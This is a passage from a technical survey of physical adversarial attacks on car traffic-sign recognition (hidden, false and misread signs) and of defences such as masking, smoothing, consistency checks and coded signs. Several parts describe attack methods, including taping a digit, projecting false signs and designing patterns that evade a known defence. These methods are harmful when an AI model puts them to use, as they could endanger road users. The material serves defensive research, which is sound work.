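The formulas' main weakness is that they assume the outcomes in different segments are independent. The sign, the pattern and the car's software stay the same throughout a drive, so a pattern that works in one segment is more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, half of all patterns work for the whole approach and the rest never work, so both hiding and appearing succeed 50% of the time. The car tests look closer to this extreme, since every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three.

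The car's speed also affects how often a hiding attack succeeds. If a sign is visible from 30 metres and the car needs one second to store it, an approach at 30 mph contains about two segments, and one at 5 mph contains about 13. An attack with a 90% success rate per segment would then succeed in 81% of the faster drives and 25% of the slower ones. The car-park tests may therefore have made hiding look harder than it would be in traffic.

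### Older attacks under the new measure

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the success of the older attacks by printing the altered stop signs, measuring at different distances how often each one fooled the model it was designed for, and applying the formula. The last row averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
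| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Calculated success per drive | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 almost always hid the sign beyond 20 metres, but the detector found it 90% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and the car would have retained that detection. FTE was weakest between 15 and 20 metres. SIB had no comparably weak range of distances and kept about half of its original success rate.

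These results depend heavily on how long the car needs to store a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The car tests showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, the formula gives SIB a success rate of about 70% for a storage time of one second, 50% for half a second and 0.1% for a twentieth of a second. The 45.1% is an average over these possibilities.

The attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% over distances and 12.6% per drive against six detectors they were not designed for. The per-drive rate is much closer to the 6.67% on production cars, which is consistent with memory explaining part of the gap.

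### False signs benefit from memory

SIB also has an appearing version, so the two can be compared directly. On the model SIB was designed for, hiding succeeded in about three times as many frames as appearing. After Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, appearing did better, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On other models, the rates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

Memory also reduces the benefit of making appearing attacks more elaborate. SIB nests one pattern inside another, with the inner one meant to work close up and the outer one from far away. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, its average success over frames rose by 22%, but its calculated success per drive rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

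Tests on cars support the prediction that false signs succeed easily. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes an early demonstration in which a projector on a drone made a driver-assistance camera in a Renault Captur report a false speed limit. In the newest test, in 2025, Ma and colleagues drove two production cars from different brands past posters they had generated. One poster imitated a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. They placed the posters in front of the car or to the side, made ten runs in each scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

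This result is not directly comparable with the 6.67% for hiding, because the cars, attacks and signs all differed. But it is what one would expect if a single stored detection is enough.

A sign on the display does not always change what the car does. Ma and colleagues also ran a simulation to test whether a false stop sign would make a car stop. Their picture stopped the car in all ten runs, while the earlier attacks, including SIB, never did. They attribute the difference to range, since a detector recognised their sign from 30 metres but SIB's only from about 15, which left the simulated car too little time to react. The formula for appearing attacks counts any stored detection as a success, even if it comes too late for the car to react.

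### Which label does the car keep?

Wang and colleagues did not test misreading attacks, so we have to infer how memory affects them. The effect depends on which label the car stores when its readings disagree. The car might keep the first label, replace it with each new one, or choose the most frequent.

Suppose a car reads a 30 km/h sign five times as it approaches. One attack makes the car read "80" with a probability of 20% at the farthest point, then 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% as it gets closer. Otherwise the car reads "30", and the five readings are independent. A second attack has the same probabilities in reverse order, so it works best from far away.

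| Label the car stores | Attack works best close up | Attack works best far away |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 90% |
| Latest | 90% | 20% |
| Most frequent | 67% | 67% |

In this example with invented probabilities, both attacks cause a misreading in 58% of frames on average, but the chance that the car stores the wrong limit ranges from 20% to 90%. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the first two rules, and add that for stop signs a driver might see the right and wrong signs alternate.

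Some published designs choose the most frequent label across recent frames. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes a small robot car that does this because its labels flickered. Edge-TSR, the dashboard system of Mishra and colleagues, also locks the label once it is chosen, so a misreading chosen early could persist even if the car reads the sign correctly close up.

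Voting works better against an attack that produces several different wrong labels. In physical tests by Kühr and colleagues, an altered 30 km/h sign was misread variously as "speed limit 70", "no vehicles" and "no passing". If a car reads such a sign correctly in four frames out of ten and gives each of these wrong labels in two, most of its readings are wrong, but "30" still wins the vote. If an attack produced the same wrong label in all six of those frames, that label would win.

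Suppose again that there are five segments and that an attack has a 50% chance of working in each. A hiding attack would succeed in 3.1% of drives, because one good detection is enough to defeat it. A misreading attack with one chosen label would succeed in 50% under any of the three rules, because one correct reading helps only if it comes at the right moment or enough others agree with it. In a car with memory, classifier errors are therefore more likely to reach the driver than equally frequent misses by the detector. No published car test has checked this.

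Older tests do show that misreadings can pass through the pipeline. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) displayed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs on a television and photographed them from several angles. They kept about 100 that almost always fooled a separate classifier, then chose some of these by hand, printed them and placed them around a test track. They then recorded the output of a car's sign-recognition system as the car drove past at 30 to 70 km/h over several laps.

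About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had been carefully selected, so a typical altered sign would probably do much worse. Some signs froze the system for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues also counted as a success. They counted no reaction as a failure, although it would have been a success in a study of hiding attacks.

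In the best-known case, the error reached the car's controls. Fortune (2020) reported that researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on the "3" of a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85, and their cruise control began to accelerate. The misreading changed only one digit, as expected from the argument about similar speed limits. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*, the attack did not work on Teslas with a newer camera from the same supplier, Mobileye. McAfee reports that Mobileye said its more recent cameras handled such cases.

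### Checks across frames

A car can also look for signs of an attack by checking whether a box moves and changes size across frames as its label would suggest. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on target-tracking systems, describes a network that predicts an object's class from its boxes in the last ten frames. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm. *FlyTrap* cites earlier results in which such checks caught 99% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

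The checks are much weaker when an attack leaves the motion looking normal. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts boxes slightly. PercepGuard, a well-known check of this kind, flagged it in only 4 of 400 scenes.

Misread road signs pose a similar problem. Signs for 30 and 80 km/h have the same shape and size, and both are stationary, so their boxes move through the image in the same way. A check based on boxes might catch a car labelled as a person, but it cannot distinguish one speed limit from another.

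The remaining sign of an attack is a label that changes from frame to frame, but some attacks cause few such changes. In one of the drives by Zimmer and colleagues, the near-infrared pattern produced the chosen wrong label in 162 of 163 frames. They conclude that consistency checks would have little effect on their attack, but they did not run any, partly because the code for some was unavailable. Not all of their drives were so consistent. When they made a stop sign look like a speed limit at 30 km/h, the attack failed in about 15% of frames, which might be enough for a check to flag the attack.

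Attackers can also design for consistency across frames. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack that uses rapidly flickering light, which a camera records as coloured stripes. The sign's position and size in the image change as the car approaches, so the attack adjusts the flicker's timing to keep the same stripes on the crop in every frame.

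Comparing two networks on the same frame avoids the need for a label to flicker. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run an object detector alongside a segmentation network, which marks the exact outline of each object. Two detections match if they overlap with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5 and have the same label. The score for an image is equivalent to:

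consistency = 2 × matching pairs ÷ (objects found by the detector + objects found by the segmentation network)

If the detector finds four objects, the segmentation network finds six and three pairs match, then six of the ten objects have a match and the consistency score is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The system treats an image with a low score as attacked.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on driving scenes they altered with PGD. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, to measure how well the score separated clean images from attacked ones. The area was above 85% for every pair, above 95% for most and 99.9% for the best. The check also detected a printed patch that hid traffic signs.

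However, the attacks targeted one network at a time. An attacker who knew about the check could try to make both networks give the same wrong answer. To catch a misread speed limit, the second network would also have to distinguish between the limits. If it labeled them all "traffic sign", the check would detect only a missing sign.

### Maps and other sensors

A map can supply a sign that the camera misses. Map data probably did not affect the tests by Wang and colleagues, because no map would have included their temporary signs on the car-park roof. They also checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no mention of any source of sign information other than the camera.

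Maps are least useful where signs have recently changed, and Zimmer and colleagues point out that map data are often missing or outdated for new roads and construction zones. If a correct map gives a limit of 80 km/h and the camera reports 20, they still expect the car to brake, since the lower limit might be real. A map may therefore protect better against a hidden sign or a falsely high limit than against a falsely low one. Using a map can also introduce errors, as when a false satellite position made Apollo look at the wrong traffic light.

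Other sensors can help confirm that an object exists, but not what is printed on it. Chen and colleagues note that the camera is the only sensor that can read traffic signs. Auriga's robot car uses a depth camera to ignore signs more than 0.85 metres away, which prevents it from reacting too early or to signs in another lane. A laser scanner might reveal that a projected sign has no plate behind it, or that a plate stands where the detector found nothing. But if the camera reads the "30" on a real plate as "80", the scanner can't reveal the mistake, because its measurements would be the same for both numbers.

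## Defences for the sign classifier and what they achieve

A classifier that read attacked signs correctly would stop attacks that cause misreading in a two-stage pipeline, but it could not recover a sign that the detector missed. Engineers have tried to build one by training on altered images, masking or repairing the image before classification, rejecting suspicious images, and adding facts about signs that a network might not otherwise use. Each of these defences reduces some errors, but none has stopped every attack that researchers tried, and most of the tests used attacks designed against a classifier that lacked the defence.

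### Adversarial training and smoothing

Adversarial training is the usual starting point. Zimmer and colleagues tested it and two kinds of smoothing against their near-infrared patterns. Local smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, so a single bright pixel among dark ones disappears. Non-local smoothing draws on a larger region. The tests used simulated attacks on German signs in very dim light (10 lux), where the attack is strongest.

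| Defence | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.76% | 95.16% |
| Non-local smoothing | 95.35% | 67.72% |
| Local smoothing | 96.56% | 61.77% |
| Adversarial training | 98.67% | 62.89% |

Each defence cut the attack's success rate by about a third, but more than six attacks in ten still worked. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on clean signs by two to three points, perhaps partly because of the numerals on them. In a 32×32-pixel image, the strokes of a digit are only a few pixels wide, so a filter strong enough to erase the pattern may also blur a 3 into an 8.

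Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested classifiers on 40 American stop signs with simulated RP2-style stickers. The classifiers had been trained with PGD, which makes faint changes across the whole image. Most did only slightly better than an ordinary classifier, and the best was right less than half the time against the stronger attacks.

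They also tried randomised smoothing, the method behind Chandrasekaran and colleagues' certified radius. The classifier is trained on noisy images, and the method returns its most frequent label over many noisy copies of the input image. Accuracy was slightly more than 60% against the stronger sticker attacks. In face recognition, accuracy against printed eyeglass frames stayed below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

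Wu and colleagues considered two explanations: training against faint changes might be too hard, or faint changes might be the wrong thing to train against. They found that the same classifiers were much more robust to the faint changes they had been trained on, which supports the second explanation. They instead trained classifiers on rectangles that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pattern. They report high robustness to both the stickers and the glasses, although the classifiers had not been trained on either shape.

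A rectangle is still a poor model of an attack that changes the light on the whole sign. Cao and colleagues tested adversarial training on infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti. Models trained on one of these attacks did noticeably worse across all four than Cao and colleagues' own repair method. Training on all four at once still left accuracy 13.8 points below that of the repair method. The researchers suggest that the altered images make signs of one class look more varied, which reduces the difference between classes. This difference is already small for speed limit signs.

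### When the attacker knows the defence

These figures would probably be worse against an attacker who planned for the defence. An attacker who knows about the median filter, for example, can pass each candidate pattern through it before checking the classifier's answer, and keep only the patterns that still fool the classifier. A search like the one Zimmer and colleagues used needs only the system's output scores, so it could run on the defended system too. They do not say whether they ran it there.

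Some defences seem strong because they block gradient-based attacks. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) round every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white before classification. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. A standard PGD attack can therefore fail even if many successful perturbations exist. They also tested a version that combined rounding with adversarial training, using an attack that approximated the rounding step to obtain a usable gradient. The classifier still labelled 91% of the attacked digits correctly, which is much better evidence of robustness than resisting an attack that had no useful gradient.

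Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If a defence crops the image at random, a perturbation designed for one crop may fail on the next, but an attacker can optimise the perturbation's average effect over many crops, a method called expectation over transformation.

Testing a defence against a single attack gives only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. A classifier that is right 80% of the time under one attack might be right only 50% of the time under a better one, so guaranteeing a minimum accuracy requires a proof.

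### Certified masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives such a proof for stickers. Its defence works with any classifier. It assumes that the attacker controls every pixel inside one square patch, anywhere in the image, and nothing outside it. The attacker may know everything about the defence.

PatchCleanser works as follows:

1. The software covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, and runs the classifier. It repeats this with the mask at every position on a grid, chosen so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever the patch is.
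2. If every masked image receives the same label, the software returns that label.
3. If not, it takes each masked image whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask, again at every position. If the label never changes, the software returns it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, the software returns the majority label.

The guarantee covers any image that, before an attack, the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and mask M covers it. With M applied, the label is correct whatever the second mask hides. Under another first mask, the patch may still be visible and produce a wrong label. Adding M as the second mask then hides the patch and corrects the label, so a wrong label can never pass the test in step 3. If the wrong label has the majority, the correct label under M is in the minority, passes the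 test and becomes the answer.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best version was 83.9% accurate on clean images and certified 62.1% of them against a patch covering 2% of the image. An object such as a dog is usually still recognisable with two small squares missing.

A speed-limit sign with its number missing could show any limit. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured how much this matters. They tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 German sign images with a patch of 5×5 pixels in a 32×32 image, or 2.4% of the area. The masks have to be larger than the patch, because the grid does not include every position:

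mask width = patch width + grid spacing − 1

With a spacing of 5 pixels, each mask is 9 pixels wide and covers about 8% of the image. The 36 masks give 666 combinations of one or two, and the image loses its certificate if the classifier mislabels it under any of them.

Masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, while the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. A small network with ordinary training could certify only 1.7% of the images, and none of the 651 that showed speed-limit signs.

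Saxena and colleagues left PatchCleanser unchanged and retrained the classifier on images with two masks already applied, choosing masks near the centre more often. The table compares the two kinds of training. The patches in the attacked images were designed to fool the classifier alone, without PatchCleanser.

| Classifier and training | Clean, with PatchCleanser | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with PatchCleanser |
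|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked images | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, PatchCleanser made the classifier slightly worse under attack, because the masks caused errors. With the new training, Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% accuracy for the ResNet-50 and measured 85.7% under their attack. Its accuracy against the worst possible patch of this size therefore lies between those two figures, which is an unusually narrow range for a defence of sign classifiers.

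The improvement probably comes from the classifier learning to recognise a sign from the parts the masks leave visible. But if two masks hide every part of the digits that distinguishes a 30 from an 80, no training can help the classifier tell them apart. Saxena and colleagues do not report how many of the signs certified after retraining were speed limits, so the gain may be concentrated on signs with more distinctive shapes and colours.

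The size of the attacked area is a more serious restriction. The printed bars used to test sign classifiers earlier in 2026 covered about 19% of a real sign, compared with 2.4% of the image here. As Zimmer and colleagues point out, their infrared pattern affects the whole sign, so a mask large enough to cover it would leave nothing to classify. Xiang and colleagues extend the method to other patch shapes and multiple patches, but a large attacked area always requires large masks.

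The certificate also assumes that the crop stays the same apart from the patch. In a two-stage pipeline, a sticker may shift the detector's box, which changes every pixel of the crop, and the proof does not cover that case. A car also cannot use the certificate to decide which individual answers to trust, because checking the certificate requires a clean image and its true label. *MRCert* (2026) describes a newer masking defence that aims to provide certified recovery during use, for images that already contain a patch.

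### Counting the shapes on a sign

The most direct defence against infrared attacks is an infrared-blocking filter over the lens. Kühr and colleagues call it the most effective protection against their infrared display. Because it works regardless of the model behind the camera, it would protect the detector as well as the classifier. However, such filters worsen low-light vision, so many carmakers leave them out. Kühr and colleagues also propose detecting their display in software, but only as a proof of concept for a particular sensor.

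Zimmer and colleagues propose a defence that requires no change to the camera. They run the image through Segment Anything, a general model that outlines every distinct region it finds, and count the regions. Their infrared attack adds many small squares to a sign, which normally contains few separate shapes, so the system treats an image as attacked if the count exceeds a threshold.

| Images | Threshold | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success rate |
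|---|---|---|---|
| Camera at fixed positions | 22 regions | 100% | 2.05% |
| Camera in a moving car | 9 regions | 96.63% | 25.3% |

These results come from photographs of real signs under real infrared light, while the figures for smoothing and adversarial training come from simulations. Zimmer and colleagues list the two sets of results side by side and conclude that counting regions does much better. It may, but the tests differ as well as the defences. In the moving-car tests, for instance, attacks succeeded in about 80% to 99% of frames when there was no defence, depending on the goal and speed.

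Even the physical results are optimistic because of how the threshold was chosen. Zimmer and colleagues chose it using the same images they report results on, and separately for the fixed and moving cameras. A car on the road has to use one threshold, or adjust it to the sign's distance, without information about which images are clean. The fixed-camera set also contained only 54 clean images. A detector that rejected one clean sign in twenty would still accept all 54 about 6% of the time.

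Segmentation gets harder when the sign is far away and its image is small, which probably explains most of the drop from a moving car. What that means for the driver depends on how the car combines frames. Suppose it discards every suspicious frame and stores the first label it accepts. If 25.3% of attacked frames get through and frames are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is:

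1 − (1 − 0.253)⁵ ≈ 77%

Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real figure could be much lower, but a detector that catches three quarters of the frames does not necessarily catch three quarters of the attacks.

Zimmer and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who knows about the count. Such an attacker could penalise patterns that produce too many regions, though the attack would then succeed less often. Other attacks may pass without adjustment. For example, a triangular shadow adds perhaps one or two regions to a sign, so the count would probably stay below the threshold.

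Rejecting an attacked image also leaves the system to decide what to do next, a problem Wu and colleagues raise about all such detectors. For example, a car that detects tampering with a speed limit sign still lacks the correct speed limit.

### Training with descriptions of signs

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé proposed LAMDA, a method for making a classifier more robust without using attacked images. LAMDA uses language to influence what the classifier learns about each sign.

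Before training starts, a vision-language model describes sample images of every class, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. The model CLIP, in an open version, then converts the descriptions into embeddings, and LAMDA averages them to get one reference point per class. It makes a second set of reference points from the class names alone. During training, a small extra network, the adapter, converts the classifier's internal features into the same space. As in CLIP itself, the class with the closest description gets the highest score, and the classifier learns to make that the correct class. The names serve a different purpose. Ordinary training treats every wrong class as equally wrong, whereas LAMDA sets a target for each class according to how similar its name is to the correct one. The total loss is:

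loss = ordinary classification loss + λ × description loss + μ × name loss

The best results came with λ and μ both set to 1. Once training ends, LAMDA removes the adapter and the text, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared ten methods, LAMDA and nine others:

- three that change training, namely softened labels, added blur and noise, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network;
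- four that process the image first, namely JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, median filtering and contrast adjustment;
- two that add randomness when the classifier runs, by resizing the image or by averaging over noisy copies.

The comparison left out adversarial training because every method had to train on clean images only. It covered four networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, on German and American signs under shadows, patterns of natural light and RP2 patches. LAMDA was the only method that improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of network, sign set and attack. The table gives the range over the four networks.

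| Signs and attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LAMDA | Largest gain for one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, natural light | 71.1–75.8% | 75.4–79.4% | 4.3 points |
| German, shadow | 56.7–71.1% | 65.9–76.3% | 12.5 points |
| German, RP2 | 50.4–66.9% | 54.8–69.1% | 5.1 points |
| American, natural light | 40.8–48.4% | 44.7–55.5% | 13.2 points |
| American, shadow | 58.4–61.6% | 64.8–70.3% | 10.2 points |
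| American, RP2 | 43.6–56.8% | 46.5–64.6% | 7.9 points |

LAMDA's consistency is impressive, since most of the nine alternatives reduced accuracy more often than they raised it. But even with LAMDA, every network misread at least a fifth of the attacked signs under every attack. The largest gain, on American signs in altered natural light, still left 44.5% of them misread.

Simple methods sometimes did better than LAMDA for one combination of network, dataset and attack. JPEG compression raised the smaller ResNet's accuracy on German signs with RP2 patches by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for LAMDA, but lowered its accuracy under shadows by 11.8 points. Averaging over noisy copies lowered the same network's accuracy on clean American signs by 72 points. This is weak evidence about randomised smoothing as Wu and colleagues used it, because the classifier here had not been trained on noisy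 images.

The descriptions seem to matter. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant text and retrained the smaller ResNet, its accuracy on shadowed German signs fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. The descriptions alone raised it by 3.0 points and the names alone by 4.9, so the two were far more effective together. Doubling both weights made the classifier worse than ordinary training on clean signs.

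It is less clear whether LAMDA helps with numerals. The descriptions of a 30 sign and an 80 sign differ by one word, and the name loss is designed to allow similar classes to have similar scores. Training this way might barely widen the margin between two speed limits, or might even narrow it. The published results combine all sign types, so they don't show the effect on numerals separately.

In the physical test with printed bars, LAMDA gave 12 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6 for ordinary training. The test used only one sign, photographed from at most 4.6 metres away, so the result is little more than a demonstration.

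All the attacks in the main tests were transfer attacks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues generated them against two small networks, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, and then showed the same images to the other classifiers. They left testing attacks with direct access to the defended network for future work. LAMDA may have made the classifiers harder to fool, or it may have made them less like the two small networks, so that attacks transferred less well. If the second explanation is right, an attacker with direct access to the defended network could succeed more often than the attacks in these tests did.

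### Checking colour, shape and text

LAMDA hopes that the classifier will learn to use a sign's visible properties. A system can also check them separately. Eykholt and colleagues add a component that finds the sign's main colour by assigning each pixel to red, blue or yellow and taking a weighted vote. Each colour has a list of possible classes, and the system accepts the classifier's label only if it is on the list:

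accepted labels = { classifier's label } ∩ { classes with the observed colour }

If nothing is left, at least one of the two components has made a mistake.

A version of this check that also covers white signs would detect a conflict if an attack made the classifier read an American stop sign as "speed limit 45". The sign would still be mostly red, and the list for red signs contains "stop" and "do not enter" but no speed limits. Checking shape as well would strengthen the conflict, because the stop sign is an octagon and an American speed limit sign is a rectangle.

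Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a German 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Both signs are white discs with a red border, and the list for that colour and shape contains all eight speed limits in GTSRB. The check works as designed but accepts the wrong label, because colour and shape don't indicate the number.

Eykholt and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to try to make the classifier mistake about 3,000 stop signs for one of eight blue signs or a yellow one. The colour check caught 93.5% of the successful attacks with a blue target and 95.3% of those with a yellow one. These attacks were not designed to evade the check, so the team also looked for changes within the same budget that altered the colour output. They found none for about 75% of the stop signs, and the rest were mostly dark or poor-quality images. An attacker who targeted both components could therefore still succeed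 in some cases, though fewer than against the undefended classifier.

That margin depends on the attack. Faint digital changes can hardly turn a red sign blue, but infrared light changes the sign's colour in the camera, and a patch along the edge could interfere with its outline. Chandrasekaran and colleagues let a classifier choose only among signs of the same shape, and found that even a perfect shape check brings limited gains.

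A strict list ignores how reliable each component is. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combine the classifier with several weaker models through weighted rules. One kind of rule states what a sign must have: if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon. Another states what is sufficient to identify it, as the word "STOP" would be. For each possible answer, the system adds up the weights of the rules that the answer satisfies:

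P(answer) ∝ exp( total weight of the satisfied rules )

Suppose that agreement with the classifier has a weight of 2, the word rule 3 and the octagon rule 1. An attack makes the classifier miss a stop sign, but the other models still detect the word and the octagon. "Stop" satisfies the word and octagon rules, so it scores 4. "Not stop" agrees with the classifier and satisfies the octagon rule, which allows other signs to have any shape, so it scores 3. The probability of "stop" is then e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e³), or about 73%, and the system outputs "stop" despite the classifier's error. The real system learns its weights from data.

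The octagon rule did not help with this correction because both answers satisfied it. Shape rules can reject a false stop sign, but recovering a real one that was misclassified requires a rule about the sign's content. For a speed limit sign, such a rule requires a model that can read the number, which is the original classification problem.

Gürel and colleagues report that their system resisted stickers, faint changes, unfamiliar attacks and ordinary image damage better than adversarial training did, including Wu and colleagues' rectangle-based version, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the combination is more robust than the classifier alone. One condition is that the models make independent errors on a given kind of sign. A single sticker across a sign's word and edge could violate this condition.

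*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) adds a general-purpose text reader. If the text on an American sign matches a known template, the system uses the text, even when the classifier disagrees. If not, two classifiers label a total of 18 random crops, and the system uses the most frequent label.

| Attack | Undefended classifier | Random crops only | Full system |
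|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| FGSM | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| PGD | 8% | 58% | 87% |
| Momentum method, a variant of FGSM with repeated steps | 10% | 53% | 87% |
| Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change | 13% | 89% | 89% |

The attacks targeted only one of the two classifiers, so the other classifier and the text reader received images designed to fool a different model. An attacker who knew the system could focus on the text reader, because its answer overrides the rest. Khan and colleagues expect text to be robust because these attacks spread their changes over the whole image, but physical attacks need not do so. The tape that made two Teslas read 35 mph as 85 altered the digit, and a text reader might well have made the same mistake.

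### Repairing the sign before classification

A checking system can detect a conflict but often lacks the information to resolve it. SafeSign, a method Cao and colleagues developed against projected light, is designed to recover that information from several pictures of the sign. It reconstructs a clean image and passes it to the existing classifier, which needs no retraining. That would suit a carmaker that buys its recognition software from a supplier.

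Cao and colleagues needed many images of damaged signs paired with clean ones to train their defence. They built one network to generate disturbances and restricted these to different parts of the sign, so the examples included both local and widespread damage. A second network combines several damaged images, learning how much weight to give each colour channel and view. Its training rewards repaired images that a recognition model labels correctly.

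Accuracy after repair averaged 94.7% across three recognition models and four kinds of light attack, a gain of 54.8 percentage points. Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than half a point. Accuracy levelled off at about six views, which a camera at 30 frames a second can supply in a fifth of a second, although frames taken so close together look nearly the same.

This test may be easier than real road conditions because of how the views were chosen. The network's inputs were damaged images drawn at random from the same type of sign, so a part damaged in one image may have been intact in another. A pattern projected onto a real sign generally covers the same part in every frame. If it hides the same stroke of an 8 each time, six views give little more evidence about that stroke than one, and the repair network could wrongly reconstruct the digit as a clean, convincing 3.

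Cao and colleagues also designed the damaged images to deceive only the recognition models. An attacker who accounted for the repair step would look for light patterns that cause the network to reconstruct the wrong sign.

### Codes that only machines can read

All these defences leave the signs unchanged, so one numeral still differs only slightly from another. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, consider adding an infrared code, similar to a QR code, that a car can read to identify the sign. The designer can then choose how much the codes for two signs differ.

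They use Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundant symbols to a message. If a code has n symbols, of which k carry the message, any two valid codes differ in at least d places, and the decoder can correct up to t errors:

d = n − k + 1

t = (d − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

A code with 15 symbols and a 3-symbol message has d = 13 and t = 6, and allows 4,096 possible signs when each symbol has 16 values. The codes for 30 and 80 would differ in at least 13 symbols, so dirt or a small sticker could damage up to six without changing the answer. Sayin and colleagues calculated that a camera that misread each symbol 10% of the time would fail to decode this code in only 0.03% of cases, rising to 1.8% if it misread 20%. A 7-symbol code that can correct only one error would fail in 15% of cases at the 10% misread rate.

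Error correction solves the numeral problem for small changes. Attackers usually keep changes small because a person would notice if, for example, a whole speed-limit sign were covered. But nobody can see that an infrared code has changed, so an attacker can alter as much of it as they like.

Sayin and colleagues therefore add a partly random alarm that generally becomes more likely as the decoder corrects more symbols. Unlike most defences here, it is designed from the start for an attacker who knows the rule and chooses the best response to it. For the 15-symbol code, false alarms occurred in 0.2% of cases at a symbol error rate of 10% and in 4.1% at 20%. These results come from calculations and simulations, without real signs or cameras.

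The alarm is unlikely to detect an attacker who replaces the whole code with a valid one for another sign, since a perfect copy contains no errors to correct. Sayin and colleagues' cost formula counts an attack as less harmful when it requires more changes, which fits an attacker who has to alter symbols one by one but not one who covers the code with a printed sheet. They suggest combining the codes with ordinary sign recognition. A car could then detect that a sign reading 30 carries the code for 80, but it would still have to choose between them.
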